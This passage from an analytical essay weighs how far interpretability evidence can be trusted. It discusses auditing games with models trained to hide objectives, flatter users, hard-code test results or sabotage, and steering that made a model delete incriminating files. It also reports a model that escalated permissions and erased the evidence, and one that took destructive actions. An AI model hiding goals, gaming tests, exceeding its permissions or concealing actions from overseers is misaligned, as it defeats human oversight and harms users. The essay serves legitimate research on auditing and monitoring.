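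The addition column is less informative because the supposed answer is a guess. Nobody knows whether Llama-3.1 adds by carrying the one, as a schoolchild would, so a low score could mean that the tools missed the carry variable or that the model doesn't have one. For a city's country, a failure is easier to attribute to the tool, since the model can at least output the country.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants improved on these results. They found circuits better by combining several searches and by dropping components whose contribution was unstable. For variables such as the answer's position, methods with non-linear maps did substantially better. That improvement may come partly from the maps themselves, because a flexible enough map can match a network to any algorithm. Trying the same maps on a network with random weights would show how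 much of it does.

### Searching a model for a planted behaviour

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model had learned to pursue high scores from the automated graders used in training, and they had also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists SAEs among the techniques and describes teams identifying the objective from active features.

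This was a proper blind test, of the kind Blondlot had refused, and the teams passed it. But it involved only four teams and one model, and when a team has several tools, its success doesn't show how it would have done without any one of them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that the same people can't repeat the test with fewer tools, because they already know the answer.

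Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which starts afresh each time. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each version of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which produced 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

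| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's replies, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

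The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that look inside helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. When models had the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with no extra tool.

One of the behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In the easiest version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. An SAE, whose active features pointed to AI governance, raised that to 8 of 16, but the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs with each of two of the text-only tools.

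Some failures came from the investigator. One model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The honesty steering hurt the investigation because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. A more capable investigator might use the same tools better, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect.

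The score counts hits and ignores false alarms, which matter more outside a game. Suppose that a tool raises the alarm for 60 per cent of models with a hidden fault and 10 per cent of sound ones, and that one model in a hundred has such a fault. Then the share of alarms that are correct is

(0.01 × 0.60) ÷ (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.057

or about 6 per cent. These figures are invented, but the benchmark could measure the false alarms by including models with nothing planted and not telling the investigator which they were.

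Anthropic has also tested its own audits in a blind game. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. Missing such a model would be alarming, but catching one is weak evidence that the audit would catch a model that conceals its sabotage.

### How the planting changes the result

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. Training a model intensively on one narrow subject can leave traces in its activations even when the input is about something else. A fault that develops during ordinary training might be more diffuse.

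Szablewski and colleagues measured how much this matters. They gave small models, with about a billion weights, one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They planted each quirk using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it about equally often, in most cases to within 6 percentage points. They then tried to detect the quirks with four tools that read or alter activations. For two of the tools, a language model that had not been told the quirk had to guess it from the tool's output on unrelated prompts.

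The results varied widely with the training method, and no method always produced the quirks that were easiest to detect. Mixing the quirk into a normal stage of the model's training often made it harder to find than the usual practice of adding it at the end. When Szablewski and colleagues trained a fresh model on the answers of a quirky one, the quirk generally became much harder still to detect, though the new model expressed it about as often. They also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because they found so little valid signal.

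A tool's score on planted behaviours depends heavily on who planted them and how. Mixing planted behaviours into normal training is probably closer to how real faults arise, but nobody has a collection of natural faults to check this against.

### Descriptions in words, with and without activations

Some newer tools describe activations in plain language. A second language model, the *verbaliser*, receives activations from the model under study (the target) and answers questions about them. These tools are easy to use, but their answers are hard to check because a language model can produce a plausible answer to almost any question.

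In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two such tools. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into an untrained verbaliser, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. With activations from Llama 3.1, LIT was right 64 per cent of the time and Patchscopes 38 per cent. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of Llama the original text instead of the activations, it was also right 64 per cent of the time. With another model, Ministral, using the text alone gave more correct answers than either tool.

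The test resembles Wood's removal of the prism, but it proves less. This is because a verbaliser that receives only activations must get some information from them, or it couldn't identify the country in the question. But that information may be only the target's input text, which a researcher already has. Li and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a network to reconstruct the text from the activations. When ordinary Llama answered from the reconstructed text, it outperformed LIT on four of the six kinds of question.

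They also trained targets on the biographies of invented people. When the facts followed stereotypes, so that a name hinted at a country, LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, it was right only 3 per cent of the time, although the target had learned the shuffled facts. LIT's answers were mostly the verbaliser's own guesses about what someone with that name would be like.

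Li and colleagues' next test was the closest parallel to the missing prism. They trained the verbaliser on invented facts and applied it to a target that had not been trained on them. Averaged over six attributes, such as favourite food, LIT was right 27 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent when both models had been trained on facts of this kind. Taking the knowledge out of the target made no clear difference to how well the tool appeared to read it. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbaliser would have scored zero when the target lacked the facts. This is too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so a verbaliser trained on the list would be right at least a tenth of the time by chance.

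Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replied with a verbaliser trained on about a million examples of several kinds. On their own version of the test with shuffled facts, it was right about 14 per cent of the time with openly available models, against 5 per cent for an untrained verbaliser. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35 per cent of the time. They also tested it on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier tool for reading internals. Most of its answers were still wrong, and it usually gave them without any sign of doubt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, later tried to improve on this method but made only marginal gains in what the verbalisers could find.

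The secret words allow a better control than withholding the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes four models and makes three copies of each, which conceal the words "moon", "ship" and "snow" respectively. The three copies read identical text, so a verbaliser that only reconstructed the text would produce the same description for each. But the right secret appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions in the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word for most of their models by subtracting the original model's activations and describing the difference. These tools can therefore recover planted secrets that aren't in the text.

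Both experiments used natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced and used in Anthropic's audit. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately. This is a sensible check, but a description can pass it by repeating the text that produced the activation. The initial training also encourages this repetition. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both models first train on summaries of the preceding text.

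In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or a writer's native language from either the original text or descriptions of its own activations. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so the information was already in the text, and the descriptions helped a weaker reader report it. This can be useful, but the advantage may disappear when the auditor is a stronger model.

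Longer training sometimes made descriptions better for rebuilding activations but left them with less information about the historical period or the model's working in mathematics. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false statements by briefly rewarding claims that a judge could verify, but the descriptions became vague when they kept this reward throughout training.

### Known answers that nobody planted

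Researchers can also get a known answer by running an experiment on a model's ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a small piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. The code defined a function with inputs called "max" and "min" but didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the names were causing it.

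They collected many behaviours like this and turned them into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would alter the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times. None of the three improved its predictions. The result was the same for a second target model and when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

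The tools' output affected the predictions, but it misled the predictor about as often as it helped. The output usually mentioned both the thing to be changed and the behaviour, without connecting them. For the changes that altered the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

This is the most relevant test so far of whether success on planted cases carries over, since all three tools had helped investigators in earlier auditing games. It is also a hard test for the tools, because Opus could already infer a lot from the conversation and the rules excluded methods that intervene on the model, such as activation patching. The test also supplied the hypothesis, whereas an auditor may want a tool mainly to suggest one. It is therefore good evidence that the tools add little when someone wants to know why a model did something, but weaker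 evidence about whether they can point to a problem nobody had thought of.

A real audit has no known answer to check against. Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. An autoencoder's description of the model's activations called the clean-up an attempt to avoid detection. That may well be right, but anyone who read the transcript might guess the same motive, and a verbaliser that had only reconstructed the text might produce the same description. The success rate for secret words doesn't measure how often such descriptions of motive are correct. Researchers could show the transcript alone to people who haven't seen the description and ask them why the model cleaned up. They could also rerun the task with a prompt that makes detection impossible and see whether the model still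 removes the evidence.

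## Readings that have held up, and where the comparison with history fails

Some claims about the inside of a network have survived much harder checks than whether a label seems plausible. The best examples concern simple things, such as curved lines and the addition of two numbers, for which researchers could make their own test cases and work out exactly what the network should do on each one.

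### Neurons that respond to curves

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued that certain neurons in the image network Inception-V1 detect curves. Each neuron responds to curves at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Many researchers doubted that neurons had such clear meanings, so Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments. Two of them, feature visualisations and the photographs that activate a neuron most, are weak on their own, but the other five are stronger.

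*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a partly blind test of one neuron. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs, drawn from the neuron's whole range of activation, by whether they contained a suitable curve. He knew the hypothesis but couldn't see the activations while sorting. He had marked nearly all the photographs that activated the neuron strongly as containing a curve, but had seen no curve in many of those that activated it more weakly.

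After hundreds of pictures, the researcher labelling them began to see afterimages, and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was in the photograph or in his eye. By his labels, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's total activation. The team then made images showing what in each photograph had activated the neuron, found subtle curves that he had missed, and called the neuron "a superhuman curve detector". The team may be right, but the images are built from the responses of the previous layer, which has its own curve detectors, so they would tend to show curves anyway.

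Artificial curves avoid this problem because the answer is known in advance. The team drew curves of many orientations and degrees of bend, and some of them activated neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Sharp angles activated the neurons less, but the activation rose as the team rounded them off. One weakness was that barely visible changes to the drawings could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

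The hardest test was to build a curve detector from the description. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) inferred a method for detecting curves from the network's weights, then set the weights of a new network by hand to use the same method. The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and orientations. A vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce a working detector. The comparison can't rule out that the original neurons occasionally respond to something else in photographs, which Olah and colleagues also allow for.

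This took months for ten neurons, though the team had expected it to take a week. The same network also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so success with curves doesn't mean every neuron has one simple meaning.

### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The model memorised those first, and started to get nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 rounds of training.

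They found that the network adds numbers roughly as people add hours on a clock. It places each number at an angle on a circle and combines the angles of the two inputs. It does this on five circles at once, and each circle has its own step size *k*, which sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. The score for a possible answer *c* is approximately

score(*c*) = sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

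For the right answer every cosine is 1, so the total is 5. A single circle would be a poor guide. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. On all five circles together, the same wrong answer scores only 1.4. (The trained network gives the circles somewhat unequal weights.)

Nanda and colleagues tested this by changing the network and measuring its loss:

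| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the output scores with the formula, using fitted weights | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73. The last row shows that the directions matter, which is a fairly weak result by itself. The second row is a much stronger result, because the formula performs slightly better than the network, which means that the parts the explanation leaves out were making the network slightly worse.

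Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to track the five circles during training. They found that the mechanism developed between about rounds 1,400 and 9,400, which the network's answers did not reveal because it was still failing on sums it had not seen. Accuracy jumped later, as the memorised answers faded.

### The same circles, another algorithm

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a similar network can use the same circles differently. They trained two transformers on remainders after division by 59. One had ordinary attention, which is how a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. It used the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other had fixed, uniform attention and used a method they call the Pizza. It took the midpoint between the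 two numbers' positions on the circle, which lies inside the circle, and worked out the answer from there.

On a single circle, the two methods give these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers, or 30 degrees on an ordinary clock. Three sums that all come to 8 show the difference:

| Sum | Clock's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 8 |
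|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The network avoids this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

When Zhong and colleagues restricted the second network to one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs. The Clock formula, which was wrong, still accounted for 75 per cent. A researcher who had never thought of the Pizza could easily have taken that as decent support for the Clock. The formulas differ in how the score depends on the difference between the two inputs, and checking that dependence told them apart.

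McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both are versions of a single, more general method. In their account, each neuron responds to a group of numbers close together on some circle, and the network finds the answer where many such groups overlap. They predicted that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number the network divides by, and confirmed this in several kinds of network. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise derives the Pizza's flat disc as a projection of the doughnut-shaped surface that other networks use.

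Even if they are right, the Clock and the Pizza still differ at a finer level, because only one of them has trouble with 1 + 7. The more general account is useful for comparing networks, but predicting a particular network's weak spots requires the specific one. As in the dispute over how networks combine shuffles, part of the disagreement is about how much detail an explanation should include.

The circles have held up well. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a robust regularity across many studies, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found related periodic structure in a network that learned the same task by generating images. The Golgi apparatus had a similar history. People kept arguing about how it works after they agreed that it exists.

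### Internal readings in safety reports

Developers of large models now cite internal readings in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) contains one of the fullest examples. The model often wrote that a test scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it recognised the tests, the results would make it look safer than it was.

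Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one and found that several SAE features related to fake or fictional content had become more active on the test scenarios. It then chose fourteen directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features, and four were differences between the activations for contrasting texts, such as introductions to a fictional scenario and a real one. The researchers suppressed each direction while the model worked through 100 invented scenarios that offered a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence.

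| Model and change | Misaligned actions in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0 |
| Steered along any of ten random SAE features | 0 |
| Most of the chosen directions suppressed | 0 to 5 |
| Most effective directions suppressed | 8 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, unchanged | About 11 |

The random features are a good control. If each ran on all 100 scenarios, they produced no misaligned actions in 1,000 attempts. That would happen only 5 per cent of the time if the true rate were as high as 0.3 per cent. A disturbance of that strength in an arbitrary direction is therefore not enough to make the model misbehave.

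The control is incomplete because Anthropic matched the strength of the random features to that of the chosen SAE features, but the four contrast directions had varying strengths of their own. Steering with one of those four produced the report's example of the model deleting incriminating files, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have degraded the model's reasoning. The researchers also tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effects without garbled output.

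A random feature is probably inactive on most of these scenarios, so suppressing it may be too easy a comparison. Anthropic could have made a better one by suppressing other features from its lists of those that had increased most. The lists include features for programming syntax and for colons in data files, as well as one for sexual role-play that ranked first on a set of scenarios about financial crime, and none of these was among the fourteen. Suppressing them would have shown whether suppressing any feature prominent in the scenarios has the same effect.

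The feature labels also need careful reading. For the four features that first drew Anthropic's attention, people replaced the automatic labels with their own. One of these is "machine-generated text", and the scenarios were synthetic, so the feature could correctly represent the text without the model having concluded that someone was testing it. Anthropic also concedes that a direction might mix awareness of testing with a tendency to behave ethically, in which case suppressing it would directly cause misbehaviour.

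Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered without steering. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the features' activations predicted misaligned behaviour slightly better than chance, even among responses that did not mention a test. With steering, misaligned actions rose to one or a few in 50 on tests of research sabotage but stayed at zero on scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, which is a fair reading of mixed evidence. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes the result as a suspicious 0 per cent that became "a more believable 8%", which treats the highest rate from fourteen directions, on one set of scenarios, as an estimate of the true rate.

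The effect has been uneven in later models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that similar steering made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but hardly changed its behaviour. Hua thinks a change in training may explain this. A commenter suggested that steering may instead suppress a model's readiness to mention a test without removing its awareness of one. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour and limited effects elsewhere, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

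Other readings concern a model's internal state while it misbehaves. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that internal analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the report for the earlier Mythos Preview, gives an example of such evidence. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active on words like "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

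That feature may respond to the subject of wrongdoing, whoever commits it. Researchers could check by giving the model a story in which somebody else empties the files, and another in which "dishonest" describes something trivial. If the feature is just as active on those, it is no evidence of guilt. The model could still have represented the action as forbidden, which is all that the claim about Mythos 5 requires, but showing this would take evidence other than the feature's name.

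### What is easier than on Mars, and what is harder

Lowell could never get the same view of Mars twice, but anyone with a copy of a neural network can rerun it on the same input and get the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Cammarata and colleagues point out that researchers can also read and change every weight, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Blondlot's critics had to travel to Nancy and remove a prism in the dark, whereas removing a component of a network or making a null system takes a line of code.

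This is a large advantage, and it should make errors easier to expose. But repeating an experiment exactly also reproduces its artefacts, so it protects against careless measurement and not against a misleading method. Cammarata and colleagues write that when every perspective on a neuron shows the same story, "it's unlikely we're missing something big". That is true if the perspectives can fail in different ways, as drawn curves and hand-set weights can. A feature visualisation and an image built from feature visualisations, however, may share a fault. Repetition also requires access to the model. Outsiders can rerun the experiments on modular addition, but they can't repeat the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic has not released its weights.

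Some things are harder than they were for astronomers. Lowell's group mapped about 400 canals, whereas one of the features in the Sonnet 4.5 report has the number 1,016,802, which suggests a dictionary of over a million. With so many candidates, striking coincidences are easy to find. The Mythos Preview notes describe a monitor that flags transcripts on which a feature reaches its 99th percentile. If such a monitor watched 100 unrelated features, the share of perfectly ordinary transcripts that it flagged would be

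1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

A flag like this is useful for deciding what to read, but by itself it is weak evidence about whether anything is wrong. Researchers also choose the layer, the steering strength, the scenarios and the dictionary, and each choice gives them another chance to find an effect.

Astronomers agreed on what would count as a canal, but interpretability researchers don't agree on whether the basic unit is a neuron, a direction or a latent, and the latents change with the size of the dictionary. They also can't expect a closer view like the one Mariner 4 gave of Mars, because they already have every number in a network at full precision. They have no agreed way to tell which description of those numbers is right. For very small networks, a hand-built copy or a mathematical proof can come close to showing which one is right. Nobody has done anything comparable for a claim about awareness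 in a large model.

### When striking structure is good evidence

Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, defend looking closely at examples in a field as young as this one. They distrust summary scores because a researcher can measure a score carefully without knowing whether it tracks anything important. In their own work, the scores for a new way of training dictionaries looked promising until they read the features. The high label scores of random networks also support their view.

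One proposed way to decide whether an observation is real is to look for a "signal of structure", a pattern so complex that it can't be noise and must have come from the object. Examples include Robert Hooke's drawings of cells and the weights that connect Inception-V1's curve detectors. Proponents argue that such findings hold up even if the researcher has cherry-picked them.

A rough calculation shows how far cherry-picking could explain a curve in a network's weights. An early curve detector connects to a later one through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, and the positive weights trace out a curve. If the 25 signs were random, a grid would match one particular pattern about once in 34 million (2²⁵) cases. A researcher who searched 100,000 grids would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding that pattern, so cherry-picking is an unlikely explanation. But a researcher who would be equally impressed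 by any of 10,000 patterns should expect about 30 matches. Neighbouring weights tend to be similar, which makes smooth patterns more common still. The evidence for the curve detectors is stronger than this calculation suggests, because there are ten of them at different orientations, and a description based on their weights was good enough to build working copies.

The second condition, that the pattern can't have come from anywhere else, is the one that usually fails. Olah and Jermyn themselves make this point about saliency maps, whose striking detail comes mostly from the photograph. The circles for modular addition meet the condition. The network receives the numbers as 113 unrelated labels, with no sign that 5 comes after 4, so the circular order must have arisen as it learned the sums. Even then, the circles alone weren't enough to tell how the network used them, since the Clock and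 Pizza algorithms have the same circles.

Lowell's maps meet the first condition but not the second. They showed hundreds of fine lines running between particular places, with dark spots where the lines met, which could not be random noise. But the observers' eyes and the earlier maps could supply as much specific detail as a real network of canals, just as the template did in the Einstein demonstration. More drawings from Flagstaff could not have distinguished between these explanations, but the sharper view at Meudon could.
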